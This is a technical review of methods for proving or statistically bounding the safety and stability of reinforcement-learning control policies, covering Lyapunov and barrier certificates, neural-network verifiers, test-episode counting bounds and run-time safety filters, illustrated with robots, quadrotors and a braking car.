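A third method divides a ReLU network into regions where it is exactly linear. Each hidden neuron outputs either zero or its input, so the network is a linear formula wherever the same neurons are active. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) finds all these regions for a Lyapunov network V. The lowest value of V in a region lies at a corner, so checking the corners proves that V is positive away from the target. The slope of V is constant within each region, so the decrease condition becomes one inequality in the equations of motion. For example, the network V = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) has two regions. For positive x, V equals x, so V falls exactly when x falls. Hyperlyve applies bound propagation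 to the equations of motion within each region, including the actions of any neural-network controller.

All of these methods take exponential time in the worst case. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking a piecewise-linear neural Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance.

### Training against counterexamples

A violating state is also useful training data. Neural Lyapunov Control, which Chang, Roohi and Gao introduced in 2019, puts training and verification in a loop:

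1. Train V, and if desired the policy as well, on sampled states.
2. Run a verifier over the whole region.
3. If the verifier finds violations, add those states to the training data and return to step 1.
4. If it proves that no violation exists, stop. V is then a certificate for the policy.

The loop may never finish because the policy is unstable, the network for V is too small to represent a valid certificate, or the verifier runs out of time. Retraining the policy along with V gives the loop more ways to succeed, but the proof then covers the retrained policy, which may perform worse on the original task.

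Early in the loop, violations are common, and it helps to find many of them at once. On an early candidate for a standard three-variable system, Hyperlyve and two competing verifiers each found a violation in about two seconds. Hyperlyve then found another 220 in different regions in the next nine seconds. Later, violations become rare. On a late candidate for a two-link robot arm, only one region contained a violation, which random testing could easily miss. Hyperlyve found it in 13 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes, while the third tool did not find it within an hour.

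### A spacecraft proof from 2024

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, applied these ideas to a spacecraft controller. A direct proof about its long-run behaviour would need one copy of the network for every time step, so a proof about 1,000 steps would involve 1,000 copies. They avoided this with a certificate V whose conditions refer to a single step. For two thresholds β < α and some ε > 0:

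- V is at most β at every starting state.
- From any state outside the goal with V ≤ β, one step lowers V by at least ε.
- V is at least α at every unsafe state.

As with the combined function of Du and colleagues, a trajectory that starts where V is at or below β never reaches an unsafe state. If V also has a lower bound, the trajectory reaches the goal, by the step-counting argument of Perkins and Barto. They built actions with the required property by hand, whereas here a verifier checks the actions of a trained network.

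Mandal and colleagues found such certificates hard to learn, so they fixed the value of V inside the goal and in the unsafe set, and used the network only for the remaining states. The third condition then holds automatically, and the verifier has fewer cases to check. For larger problems, they trained a sequence of certificates separately and verified them together.

With these changes, they proved that the spacecraft would reach its destination and never break a nonlinear limit on its velocity. This is strong evidence that a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning can be certified. However, they had to keep the controller and the certificate network small enough for the verifier to handle.

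### What recent methods can handle

Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with three other methods, limiting each run to one hour. Each method had to find a Lyapunov function and prove it valid. The table gives average times for successful runs.

| System | State variables | Neural-network controller | Hyperlyve | Fastest other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Yes | 11 s | 318 s |
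| Two-link robot arm | 4 | Yes | 3,194 s | No usable proof |
| Lorenz equations | 3 | No | 43 s | 251 s |
| Epidemic model | 7 | No | 13 s | 642 s |
| Epidemic model | 10 | No | 77 s | No usable proof |

The number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty. The arm took about 41 times as long as the ten-variable epidemic model, which has no controller and simpler equations. The arm's proof also covers only joint angles within 22.5° of the target and low joint speeds. Its controller was trained by a method other than reinforcement learning.

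Yarbrough and colleagues also tested how fast Hyperlyve divides larger networks into linear regions. In a reinforcement learning policy for an aerospace task, with eight inputs and two hidden layers of 256 neurons, it found 6.4 million regions in under 16 minutes. They did not prove this policy stable, so the timing covers only the first stage.

Their claim of stability throughout a chosen box is also too strong in general, because the check inside the box guarantees convergence only from a region V ≤ c that fits inside the box. One of their test systems is dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂, on a box from −10 to 10 in each variable. A trajectory that starts at (10, 10) leaves the box at once, because x₁ grows at a rate of 90. It does return, since x₂ shrinks to zero and x₁ then shrinks too, but the check does not prove this.

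Wei and colleagues checked systems with more state variables, using controllers trained together with V. On a graphics processor, checking the decrease condition took 13 seconds for a cart-pole (four variables), 506 seconds for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane (six) and 9.5 hours for an industrial robot arm (eight). dReal had not finished checking the cart-pole after four hours. These times exclude training, so they are not directly comparable with those for Hyperlyve. None of these results covers a drone flying freely in three dimensions, which has twelve variables.

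Proof assistants can also check certificates written as formulas. In the system by Cao and colleagues, a language model proposes a certificate and, where needed, a control rule. Solvers check the conditions, and a second agent tries to prove any unresolved ones in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The system produced verified certificates for 81 of 105 problems, including 22 that the solvers alone could not settle. In one example, with h = 1 − x₁² − x₂², the solvers proved three of the four conditions. The last one involved a cosine and an unbounded region, and Lean confirmed that h rises at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the boundary. Lean needs no numerical tolerance and does not have to exclude a region around the target. But the control rules tested were short formulas, so the results do not show that the method works for a large trained network.

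### Leaving less to prove

Designers can build some of the conditions into the network. *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates* (Pauli and Barreau, 2026) uses a network for V that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, whatever its weights, so only the decrease condition is left to training. The method constructs a copy of the controlled system, altered just enough to make V fall at a required rate. Training then reduces the gap between the real controlled system and this copy.

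The real system is also stable if stability has already been proved in a neighbourhood of the target and the gap is small enough everywhere outside that neighbourhood. Training reduces the gap only on average over samples, so this condition still needs a proof. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) adds formal verification over continuous regions to joint training with structured networks, for systems whose equations are known.

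Another approach separates the proof about the physics from the check on the network. *Vancomycert* (2026) describes an earlier method, VerSAILLE, in which the designer first proves that a range of actions is safe. The guarantee then holds for unlimited time for any network that always stays within this range. For the braking car, the range could be the accelerations that the barrier condition permits. A verifier would then only have to check that the network's output stays within this range for every distance and speed. After retraining, the designer would repeat the check but not the proof. Researchers have demonstrated the method on collision avoidance for aircraft.

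### Why the critic is not already a certificate

A trained critic seems a natural candidate for V, because it estimates the total future cost and that cost should fall as the system approaches its target. Discounting can prevent this. If ℓ is the cost of the current step, the exact value function satisfies J(s) = ℓ + γJ(s′), and so

J(s) − J(s′) = ℓ − (1 − γ)J(s′).

J falls only if the current cost exceeds (1 − γ)J(s′). Suppose a machine reaches its target after three steps that cost 1, 10 and 10, and γ = 0.9. The values of J along the way are 18.1, 19, 10 and 0. J rises at the first step, even though the machine is approaching the target, because discounting reduces the two costs of 10 more when they are further in the future. Without discounting, the values would be 21, 20, 10 and 0, so J would fall at every step.

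The value function can also be finite for an unstable system. In the earlier one-state example, x′ = 2x + u, the optimal policy at γ = 0.2 is unstable. Its value function is about 2.24x², which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, but away from the target it nearly doubles at every step.

Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, make two changes. They add a learned correction to the critic's value, so that V can differ from J where J has the wrong shape. They also replace the usual decrease condition with one on a weighted average over the next M steps:

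(1/M)[σ₁V(s₁) + σ₂V(s₂) + … + σ_M V(s_M)] < V(s₀).

The weights σ cannot be negative and must average at least 1, so at least one of the next M values must be lower than V(s₀). Applying the condition again from that state gives an even lower value, and the system converges even if V rises in between. In the three-step example, J meets the condition for M = 2 and equal weights without any correction. From the first state, the average of the next two values is 14.5, which is below 18.1.

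An earlier method adds a quadratic correction to J but keeps the one-step condition. In the one-state example, it could prove stability only for γ above 0.81. Long and colleagues lowered this limit to 0.62 by using two steps and well-chosen weights, and more steps brought it closer to the true limit of one third.

The multi-step condition gives a weaker safety guarantee. A trajectory can leave the region V ≤ c for a few steps before returning, so the region is no longer forward invariant, and the machine could hit an obstacle just outside it.

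Long and colleagues applied the method in two ways. One produced formal proofs, but the other, used for policies trained by reinforcement learning, only tested the condition on sampled states. Outside a small neighbourhood of the target, the condition held at all 10,000 states for three pendulum policies and all 1,000,000 states for two cart-pole policies. They describe this as certifying the policies, but violations could remain between the samples.

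The formal proofs cover small controllers trained together with V, using fixed weights σ and α,β-CROWN as the verifier. The table gives the volume of the region from which convergence is proved. The units differ between systems, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| System | State variables | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 42.9 | 76.7 | 89.6 |
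| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 21.8 | 23.4 | 23.9 |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 103.3 | 109.5 | 113.5 |

Looking three steps ahead doubled the region for the pendulum but enlarged the other two by only about 10%. Verification also took longer, because the verifier had to bound several future states. For the quadrotor, the largest region fills about 4% of the searched box. This is less restrictive than the percentage suggests, since a six-dimensional box with sides 59% as long would fill the same share.

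The pendulum in the formal proof is also much easier to control than the one in the reinforcement learning test. Its motor can produce about eight times the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal, while the motor in the reinforcement learning test can produce only a fifth of the torque needed to do so and has to swing the pendulum back and forth to raise it. The verified controllers had at most four layers of eight neurons. Long and colleagues say that verifying reinforcement learning policies together with learned weights and certificates is still too demanding for existing tools.

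### What the proof leaves out

A proof about a model applies to the real machine only to the extent that the model is accurate. Wei and colleagues can allow for model error if the designer has a reliable limit on it. Suppose the model is dx/dt = −x, but the true rate differs from it by up to 0.1. With V = x², the rate of change of V is at most −2x² + 0.2|x|. This bound is negative only when |x| is above 0.1, so the system ends up within 0.1 of the target. If the error limit holds with 95% confidence, the guarantee also holds with 95% confidence.

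Hu and colleagues estimate the model from recorded data and, when the data are noisy, can extend the proof to every model that fits them. They assume the designer has listed every term that might appear in the equations. If air resistance matters and the list omits it, the proof may not cover the real machine.

Simplifying the model to make verification easier adds another gap. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the equations of a quadrotor with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. A proof for that network applies to the original equations only if someone also bounds the approximation error. Hyperlyve keeps the original equations but requires them to be smooth, which excludes a walking robot whose speed changes abruptly when a foot hits the ground.

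The controllers in these proofs also receive the exact state. To allow for sensor errors, the verifier must check every combination of a true state and a possible reading. For the braking car, errors in distance and speed add two variables, so a grid with 100 values per variable grows from 10,000 cells to 100 million. For a policy that reads camera images, the verifier would need a model of what the camera shows at every state, including in glare or rain.

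Finally, the designer has to define failure correctly. A proof that the car never hits the wall does not show that it will avoid a person in its path, unless the failure set includes hitting people and the model describes how they move. The proof also applies only to the exact network the verifier checked. If an engineer retrains the policy or rounds its weights to fit a smaller chip, the verifier has to check it again.

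## What can test runs and data guarantee when no exact model exists?

Test runs can bound how often a trained policy fails without any knowledge of the network or the dynamics. The bound applies only to the tested conditions, and establishing a very low failure rate takes a great many episodes. Barrier and Lyapunov functions learned from data are meant to guarantee more, such as a limit on risk over a long run or eventual convergence. But in two methods published in 2026, the conditions for such guarantees are nearly or completely impossible to meet.

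### Counting failures

Suppose a policy fails in each episode with probability p. The chance that n independent episodes all end without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is below 5% whenever p is above

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

so after n clean episodes the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is no higher than this.

| Episodes without a violation | Upper bound on the failure probability |
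|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

95% confidence means that a policy whose failure probability is above the bound has less than a 5% chance of passing the test. It takes about 30,000 test trips without a crash to show, with that confidence, that a fleet making 10,000 trips a day will average less than one crash a day.

A similar bound allows for some failures. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many episodes it takes to show, with 90% confidence, that a policy fails less than 5% of the time. It takes 45 episodes if none fails, 77 if one fails, 306 if ten fail and 2,275 if a hundred fail.

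The policy must stay fixed, so any retraining restarts the count of test episodes. The episodes must also be independent, with starting states that vary as they will in use. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that an episode of 1,000 steps is only one trial, and that trials on real robots may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator.

Finally, the test conditions must match the conditions of use. GS and colleagues tested twelve policies, trained with four algorithms on three simulated tasks, for 10,000 episodes each. An episode failed if the robot did not complete its task or if its safety cost exceeded 100. Only two policies met the 5% limit on failures. A PPO-Lagrangian policy trained with a cost limit of 25 exceeded a cost of 100 in 80% of episodes. One of the two that passed, a navigation policy, failed in 2.9% of episodes. Random noise in its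 motor commands, at 10% of their range, raised the rate only to 3.0%, but noise in its sensor readings raised it to 39% at an intensity of 5% and to 67% at 10%.

### Stopping early and picking winners

The tester must also choose the number of episodes in advance. A policy that fails in exactly 5% of episodes has a 9.9% chance of getting through 45 episodes without a failure. If the tester responds to a single failure by extending the test to 77 episodes, the policy's total chance of passing rises to 14.5%, and further extensions raise it more. GS and colleagues suggest adding episodes when early results look promising, but their bound does not account for this. *Physical AI* notes that such bounds do not hold when the tester uses the results so far to decide when to stop, and describes a sequential test that does. In comparisons of robot policies, that test needed up to 32% fewer trials.

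Choosing the best of many policies on the same tests causes a similar error. Suppose a team trains 20 policies, each of which fails in 8% of episodes, and tests each one 50 times. Each policy has a 1.5% chance of passing all 50 tests, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 27%. If the team picks that policy and applies the bound for a single policy, it will report a failure rate below 5.8% when the true rate is 8%.

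The simplest remedy is to test the chosen policy on 50 fresh episodes. The team can instead divide the 5% error allowance among the 20 policies, but this raises the bound for 50 clean episodes from 5.8% to 11.3%. Getting back to 5.8% would take twice as many episodes for every policy, or 1,000 more in total. The same problem arises when a team uses its test episodes to decide when to stop training.

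### Why margins from old data failed

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, applied this kind of testing to policies with a safety filter. The filter used a learned Koopman model to predict whether an action would satisfy the barrier condition. This model adds many functions of the state to the state itself, so that the longer list of variables changes almost linearly from one step to the next. To allow for the model's errors, they tightened the barrier condition by a margin that covered 95% of the errors in held-out data.

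That data came from the policy that collected the model's training data. On new episodes from that policy, the margin covered 94% to 96% of errors. On policies trained later, it covered far fewer, as few as 3% for one quadrotor policy.

The cause was a lack of variety in the recorded actions. The policy that collected the data added so little random noise to its actions that only about 3% of their variation was independent of the state. Similarly, if a car in a data set always brakes in proportion to its speed, the data fit a model in which the brakes slow the car just as well as a model in which the brakes have no effect and the car slows by itself. Both models predict that driver's trips correctly, but only the first is useful for a driver who brakes differently. In one quadrotor model, the estimated effect of one of the four motors had the wrong sign.

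Collecting data with much more action noise mostly fixed the problem for the quadrotors. The table shows the median share of errors that the margin covered on the trained policies. The target was 95%.

| Task | Little action noise | More action noise |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor in a plane, hovering | 72% | 96% |
| Quadrotor in a plane, following a path | 54% | 88% |
| Quadrotor in 3D, hovering | 80% | 96% |
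| Quadrotor in 3D, following a path | 31% | 93% |
| Walker (two-legged robot) | 23% | 64% |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 18% | 53% |

Keeping the poor model and recalculating the margin from the new policy's data did not work. The margins grew by a factor of 5 to 13, and on some constraints they used up most of the correction the motors could supply.

### Testing margins in a fixed order

Even a margin that covers 95% of errors at each step says little about a whole episode. Kushwaha and Biron therefore tested the policy and filter together, without relying on the model's accuracy:

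1. Before testing, they set the acceptable risk at 5% of episodes and listed six margins, from eight times the calibrated margin down to zero.
2. They ran 300 fresh episodes with the largest margin. It passed if at most eight episodes were unsafe.
3. After a pass, they tested the next margin on another 300 fresh episodes.
4. At the first failure they stopped, and kept the last margin that had passed.

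Testing several margins this way does not raise the chance of a wrong certificate above 5%. The procedure can end with a margin whose true risk is more than 5% only if the first such margin on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The order matters because a designer who tried all six margins and kept the best would have six chances to pass a test by luck.

They applied the procedure to 120 policies trained without a filter. Forty came from ordinary soft actor-critic (SAC), and the rest from versions with a safety penalty or a Lagrange multiplier. Of the 120, 78 passed a single test of 300 episodes as trained, and 114 passed after the filter was added.

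| Policies | Certified as trained | Certified with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAC, cart-pole | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Ordinary SAC, quadrotors | 12 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Ordinary SAC, Walker and HalfCheetah | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Penalty or multiplier, cart-pole | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Penalty or multiplier, quadrotors | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Penalty or multiplier, Walker and HalfCheetah | 13 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

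More than half of the 36 additional certificates went to ordinary SAC policies, which had no safety term. On the cart-pole and the quadrotors, the filter barely reduced return. On Walker and HalfCheetah, where the constraint is a speed limit, it cut the average return of the ordinary SAC policies from 7,267 to 543.

The cart-pole certificates are slightly weaker than the others because they took two attempts, which together have up to a 10% chance of producing a wrong certificate. The first test failed because the largest margin made the barrier conditions impossible to satisfy together, so Kushwaha and Biron had to draw up a second, shorter list.

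The certificates also cover only the limits that have a barrier function. In 3D, SAC policies trained with the filter never broke such a limit in normal conditions, but they broke other limits, such as those on speed and angle, in 6.3% of steps when hovering and 12.6% when following a path. Adding a Lagrange multiplier for the remaining limits reduced both figures to 0.0%. PPO policies trained with the filter broke a limit that had a barrier function in 6% of 3D episodes.

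### Where the filter failed

In one navigation task, a robot runs along a narrow corridor and can push only in the direction it faces. To avoid a wall, it must turn before pushing, and a filter that looks one step ahead cannot plan this. SAC policies trained with the filter were unsafe in 26% of episodes, compared with 16% for SAC with a multiplier and no filter. None of the five was certified at any margin. On a similar task, in which the robot circles inside a square, the filter-trained policies had no unsafe episodes.

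Walker also remained difficult. With the margin used in training, the filter-trained SAC policies broke the speed limit in 80% of episodes. The certified margins cut this to 0.1%, but the return fell from 2,546 to 318, largely because the robot barely moved.

The filter also failed after small changes to the quadrotor. When the quadrotor was 5% heavier, it broke the altitude limit in every 3D episode. Its thrust could vary by only 10% around the level needed to hover, so the extra weight used up half its spare lift. Replacing the learned model with an accurate physical model of the original quadrotor did not change the result.

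A designer can include such changes in the test. Kushwaha and Biron drew one of six conditions at random for each episode, and 19 of 20 filter-trained SAC policies for the quadrotors passed. An overall failure limit of 5% across six equally likely conditions still allows a 30% failure rate in one of them. With the certified margins, up to 16% of the heavier quadrotor's 3D episodes remained unsafe. No cart-pole policy passed, because a one-step delay in the actions alone made about a third of all episodes unsafe.

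All of these results come from simulation, and they replace those in an earlier version of the study. Kushwaha and Biron withdrew some of that version's claims, including a 96.8% reduction in quadrotor violations, after they discovered that the benchmark had been ignoring their settings and starting many episodes outside the angle limit.

### Barriers for random systems

Counting treats an episode as a single yes-or-no result. A barrier for a random system uses information about each step instead, and can bound the risk over any number of steps. Let B be a function of the state that is never negative and is at least ν in every unsafe state. Suppose also that its expected value never rises:

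E[B(s′) | s] ≤ B(s).

Now imagine that the system freezes as soon as it becomes unsafe. B doesn't change while the system is frozen, so after T steps its expected value is still at most B(s₀), the starting value. In the runs that became unsafe B is at least ν, and in the others it is at least zero. Therefore

ν · P(unsafe by step T) ≤ B(s₀), or P(unsafe by step T) ≤ B(s₀)/ν.

The right-hand side does not depend on T, so the bound holds for any length of time. For the same reason, a gambler who starts with £5, plays only fair games and cannot borrow has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £100. This result is called Ville's inequality, and *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) applies it to machines with neural-network controllers.

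Often nobody can find a function whose expected value never rises. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) lets the expected value rise by up to c per step, and the bound becomes

P(unsafe by step T) ≤ (B(s₀) + cT)/ν.

With B(s₀) = 0.01, ν = 1 and c = 0.0001, the risk is at most 11% over 1,000 steps. Over 10,000 steps, the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

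The ordinary barrier function h gives a weak bound when its condition holds only on average. Suppose h never exceeds M, and its expected value at the next step is at least ρh. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) shows that the chance of leaving the safe set within K steps is at most 1 − ρᴷh(s₀)/M, by an argument like the one in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023). Without randomness, the same condition would keep the system safe forever. With ρ = 0.99, the bound is 63% after 100 steps, even for a system that starts in the safest possible state. The true risk may be much lower, but proving that requires more information, such as a limit on the size of the disturbances.

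### Learning such a barrier during training

The difficulty without a model is the expected value of B at the next state. Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimate it from recorded transitions while the policy trains:

- They label the recorded states safe or unsafe and fit B as a sum of smooth bumps centred on those states, so that it is low in safe states and high in unsafe ones.
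- For any state and action, they estimate the expected next value of B as a weighted sum over the recorded next states. Transitions that began with a similar state and action get the largest weights.
- They add an allowance for the error in this estimate, calculate c, and put it into the bound above.

When the system enters an unsafe state, the algorithm also fits a simple local model and uses it to choose a nearby action that should lead back to safety. Because it steps in only after a violation, violations still occur during training. A simulated four-legged robot had about 105,000 in 600,000 training steps. On four walking robots, the trained policies had no violations in testing and earned the highest return of the five algorithms compared, but they did no better than the others on the two smallest tasks.

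Majumdar and colleagues also report a guaranteed probability of safety for each of seven tasks, ranging from 57% to 97%. The guarantee assumes that the unknown dynamics belong to a particular class of smooth functions and that the samples are independent. Drawing samples at random from stored training data does not ensure that they are independent, because the stored transitions come from the same few trajectories. The guarantee also requires that B never be negative, but the fitting method does not enforce this.

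A more serious problem is that the published formula for c takes the minimum over states, which gives the value for the most favourable state. The theorem holds only if c is large enough for every state, which requires a far larger value. With 2,000 samples, the error allowance is at least 9% of ν per step. Where B is already at its lowest, its expected value can hardly fall any further to offset this, so c must be about 0.09ν or more. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, the bound on the probability of failure is then about 90, and any bound above 1 is useless. It would take more than a billion samples to reduce the error allowance's share of this bound to 0.1. The reported safety probabilities therefore do not follow from the theorem, and 300 test episodes of the finished policy would give a better-founded figure.

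### A stability bound from a finite number of runs

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, aim to do for stability what counting does for safety. They call a random system stable if its expected squared distance from the target shrinks to zero. Their algorithm, L-REINFORCE, records M trajectories of T steps each and averages the following quantity over all the steps:

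L(s′) − L(s) + a · (squared distance from the target).

L is a learned Lyapunov function with values between 0 and L_max, a is a small positive constant, and the squared distance is capped. If the average is −ε or lower, their theorem puts the probability that the system is stable at no less than

1 − exp(−2M[(ε − 2b₁/Tʳ)/b₂]²).

The constants b₁ and b₂ depend on the ranges of L and the distance, and b₁ is larger than L_max. The exponent r, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly the system settles into its long-run behaviour.

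Increasing the number of trajectories M reduces sampling error. If everything else stays the same, doubling M squares the exponential term, so a 10% chance of error becomes 1%. A short trajectory may also not represent how the system behaves in the long run. The term 2b₁/Tʳ allows for this, and it shrinks as the trajectory length T grows, regardless of M.

The theorem assumes that the system has a single long-run distribution of states and approaches it at a known rate, and that the starting states cover a region around the target. It also requires ε to be at least b₁/Tʳ, which no data can satisfy. Along one trajectory, the changes in L add up to its final value minus its starting value, so L cannot fall by more than L_max in total, or L_max/T per step on average. ε can therefore be at most L_max/T, which is always less than b₁/Tʳ. For example, with L_max = 1,000, T = 250 and r = 0.5, ε cannot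 exceed 4 but would have to be at least 63. Longer trajectories make the mismatch worse, because L_max/T shrinks faster than b₁/Tʳ.

The algorithm can still be useful without the guarantee. Because the intermediate values of L cancel, L-REINFORCE amounts to adding a penalty on the final state to REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. In a cart-pole simulation, L-REINFORCE brought the cart and pole to rest from several starting positions, while REINFORCE left the cart away from its target and the pole swinging.

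A designer can also get a valid bound on the chance of failing to settle by counting the test episodes that fail to do so. Suppose an episode lasts a minute and counts as a failure unless the pole stays within one degree of upright for the last ten seconds. If all 300 fresh episodes pass, the chance of failing to settle is below 1% with 95% confidence. This bound covers only that minute, so the pole could still fall in the next one.

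## Does the deployed policy still need a run-time safety filter?

A designer who needs a guarantee usually has to keep the filter. In the experiments below, removing it after training raised the failure rate, from 1% to about 7% in one case and to 100% in another. But a filter guarantees safety only under conditions that many published designs do not meet. In a comparison by Xu and colleagues, vehicles still collided under five of the eleven filters.

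### The filter as an optimisation problem

The filter sits between the policy and the motors. At each step the policy proposes an action â, and the filter looks for the nearest action that satisfies the barrier condition:

minimise ‖a − â‖², subject to dh/dt + αh ≥ 0.

In most mechanical models dh/dt depends linearly on the action, so the condition has the form c·a ≥ b. The vector c measures how strongly each component of the action affects dh/dt, and b collects everything else. This makes the problem a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly. With a single condition and no limits on the action, the solution has a formula:

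a = â, if c·â ≥ b

a = â + (b − c·â)c/‖c‖², otherwise.

The barrier residual of the proposed action is c·â − b. If the residual is zero or more, the filter leaves the action unchanged. Otherwise, it moves the action along c just far enough to bring the residual to zero.

For the braking car, c = −v/2 and b = v − αh. At 6 m from the wall and 4 m/s, with α = 0.5, c = −2 and b = 3. If the policy proposes coasting, the formula gives 0 + 3 × (−2)/4 = −1.5, so the car brakes at 1.5 m/s². If the policy proposes braking at 1.8 m/s², the filter does not change the action. If the policy always proposed coasting, the filter would correct it at every step, and h would fall from 2 m to 1.2 m after one second and 0.7 m after two, as the car kept approaching the wall without reaching it.

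### What the guarantee needs

The filter's guarantee does not depend on how well training went, but it does have conditions of its own:

- The barrier must be valid, so that at every state in the safe set some action within the machine's limits satisfies the condition.
- If there are several barriers, one action must satisfy all of them at once. Two obstacles can otherwise demand opposite movements.
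- The model and the state estimate must be accurate enough. If wet tyres turn a command of −1.5 m/s² into −1.2 m/s², the car's residual is −0.6 instead of the zero that the filter calculated.
- The controller must act often enough, or keep a margin for what happens between steps, as the earlier sampling bound shows.

The formula above doesn't account for the brakes' limits. At 3 m and 4 m/s, it gives −2.25 m/s², but the brakes can supply only −2 m/s², so a solver that includes the limits finds no solution.

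A vehicle can enter such a state while obeying the filter, as in the earlier example of a barrier that left out the braking distance. Xu and colleagues describe the same weakness in one-step filters for traffic, which may not require braking until the gap is already shorter than the stopping distance.

### Slack variables

A common way to keep the solver from failing is to let it break the condition at a high price. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, did this in an early combination of deep reinforcement learning and a barrier filter. Their program minimises the size of the correction plus Kε, subject to the actuator limits and

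h(s′) ≥ (1 − η)h(s) − ε.

Here η is the fraction by which h may fall in one step, ε is the slack, and K is a very large constant such as 10¹². A statistical model estimates the unknown part of the dynamics and supplies a margin for its uncertainty. On a pendulum and a car-following task, the algorithms with the filter kept the system safe throughout training and learned faster than the same algorithms without it.

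Cheng and colleagues also prove what remains when the program uses slack. Adding ε/η to both sides of the condition gives

h(s′) + ε/η ≥ (1 − η)(h(s) + ε/η),

which is an ordinary barrier condition for a larger set, h ≥ −ε/η. With η = 0.1 and a slack of at most 2 cm, the system strays at most 20 cm over the edge. The result inherits the error probability of the statistical model, and the limit on slack has to hold throughout the larger set.

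The braking car fails that last requirement in the stepwise simulation from the first section, where h falls by 1 cm per step even under full braking. The car needs 1 cm of slack at h = 0 and more as h becomes more negative. By the edge of the larger set, the required slack exceeds whatever limit the designer chose. Slack therefore keeps the program running without making the car safer. A designer who uses slack should record how often it is above zero, because the original guarantee does not cover those steps.

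### Deadlock and computing cost

A filter can also stop a robot from finishing its task, as with the robot stuck in front of the pillar in the first section. The correction always points along c, which for that robot is directly away from the pillar, so it does not push the robot sideways. The one-step filter in the earlier Koopman study had a similar weakness in a narrow corridor, where it could not plan a turn. The policy or a planner has to steer the robot around the obstacle.

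Computing time depends on the filter's design. The one-condition formula takes almost no time, which is why Yang, Werner and colleagues could apply it in 4,096 simulated worlds at once. Predictive filters plan several steps ahead at each decision. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) object that the solvers in these filters are slow and have unpredictable run times, so they instead train a network that mimics about ten solver iterations. The network's structure allows a formal check after training, but only for systems with linear dynamics.

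In traffic, computation time depends on whether the vehicles' actions are computed separately or together. In Xu and colleagues' work, each step took about 13 ms when each vehicle computed its own action, well within the 100 ms available. A single program for all vehicles took 81 ms, but exceeded the limit once there were 20 vehicles.

### CBF-RL: training with a filter and running without one

Yang, Werner and colleagues designed CBF-RL so that the robot could work without the filter after training. During training, the filter corrects each proposed action before the simulator carries it out. But the safety reward described earlier depends on the proposed action, so the policy loses reward for relying on the filter.

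They trained four policies for the disc-shaped robot described earlier: one with both the filter and the safety reward, one with only the filter, one with only the safety reward, and one with neither. The table shows how often each policy reached its goal in 1,000 random test worlds.

| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
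| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

The safety reward made almost no difference to success when the filter was on (99.0% against 98.8%), but a very large difference when it was off. Without the filter, the policy trained with the filter but no safety reward did worse than the policy with no safety training, presumably because it had learned to depend on the filter's corrections.

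The benefit of training with the filter is less clear. With the filter off, the policy trained with both the filter and the reward beat the reward-only policy by 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance in 1,000 tests. The gap was wider, 91.7% against 87.6%, when random disturbances of about a fifth of the robot's top speed affected its motion. The choice of test worlds can't explain a difference that large, but there is only one figure per method, so luck in training may explain part of it. The advantage was clearer during training, when both policies that used a filter learned quickly and avoided violations.

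None of these percentages is a guarantee. Removing the filter from the best policy raised its failures from 10 to 73 in 1,000. By the previous section's counting method, we can say with 95% confidence that the unfiltered policy's failure rate is below about 9%, but only for worlds drawn in the same way as the test worlds.

### The humanoid trials

Yang, Werner and colleagues then used the same training on a Unitree G1 humanoid and ran the trained policy without a filter. They wrote the barriers for simplified models. For obstacles, the barrier h was the distance between the robot and a cylinder, and the model assumed the robot could set its walking velocity at will. For stairs, h was the distance from the swinging foot to the next riser, which was meant to keep the toe from hitting the riser.

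On an indoor course, a camera located the obstacles, and the robot changed its speed and direction to avoid them even when the operator's command would have led to a collision. It then climbed 14 cm steps made from wooden pallets. It also climbed 30 cm steps, where the robot caught its feet and stumbled when it ran a policy trained without the barrier changes. Outdoors, it climbed concrete stairs of two sizes and textures.

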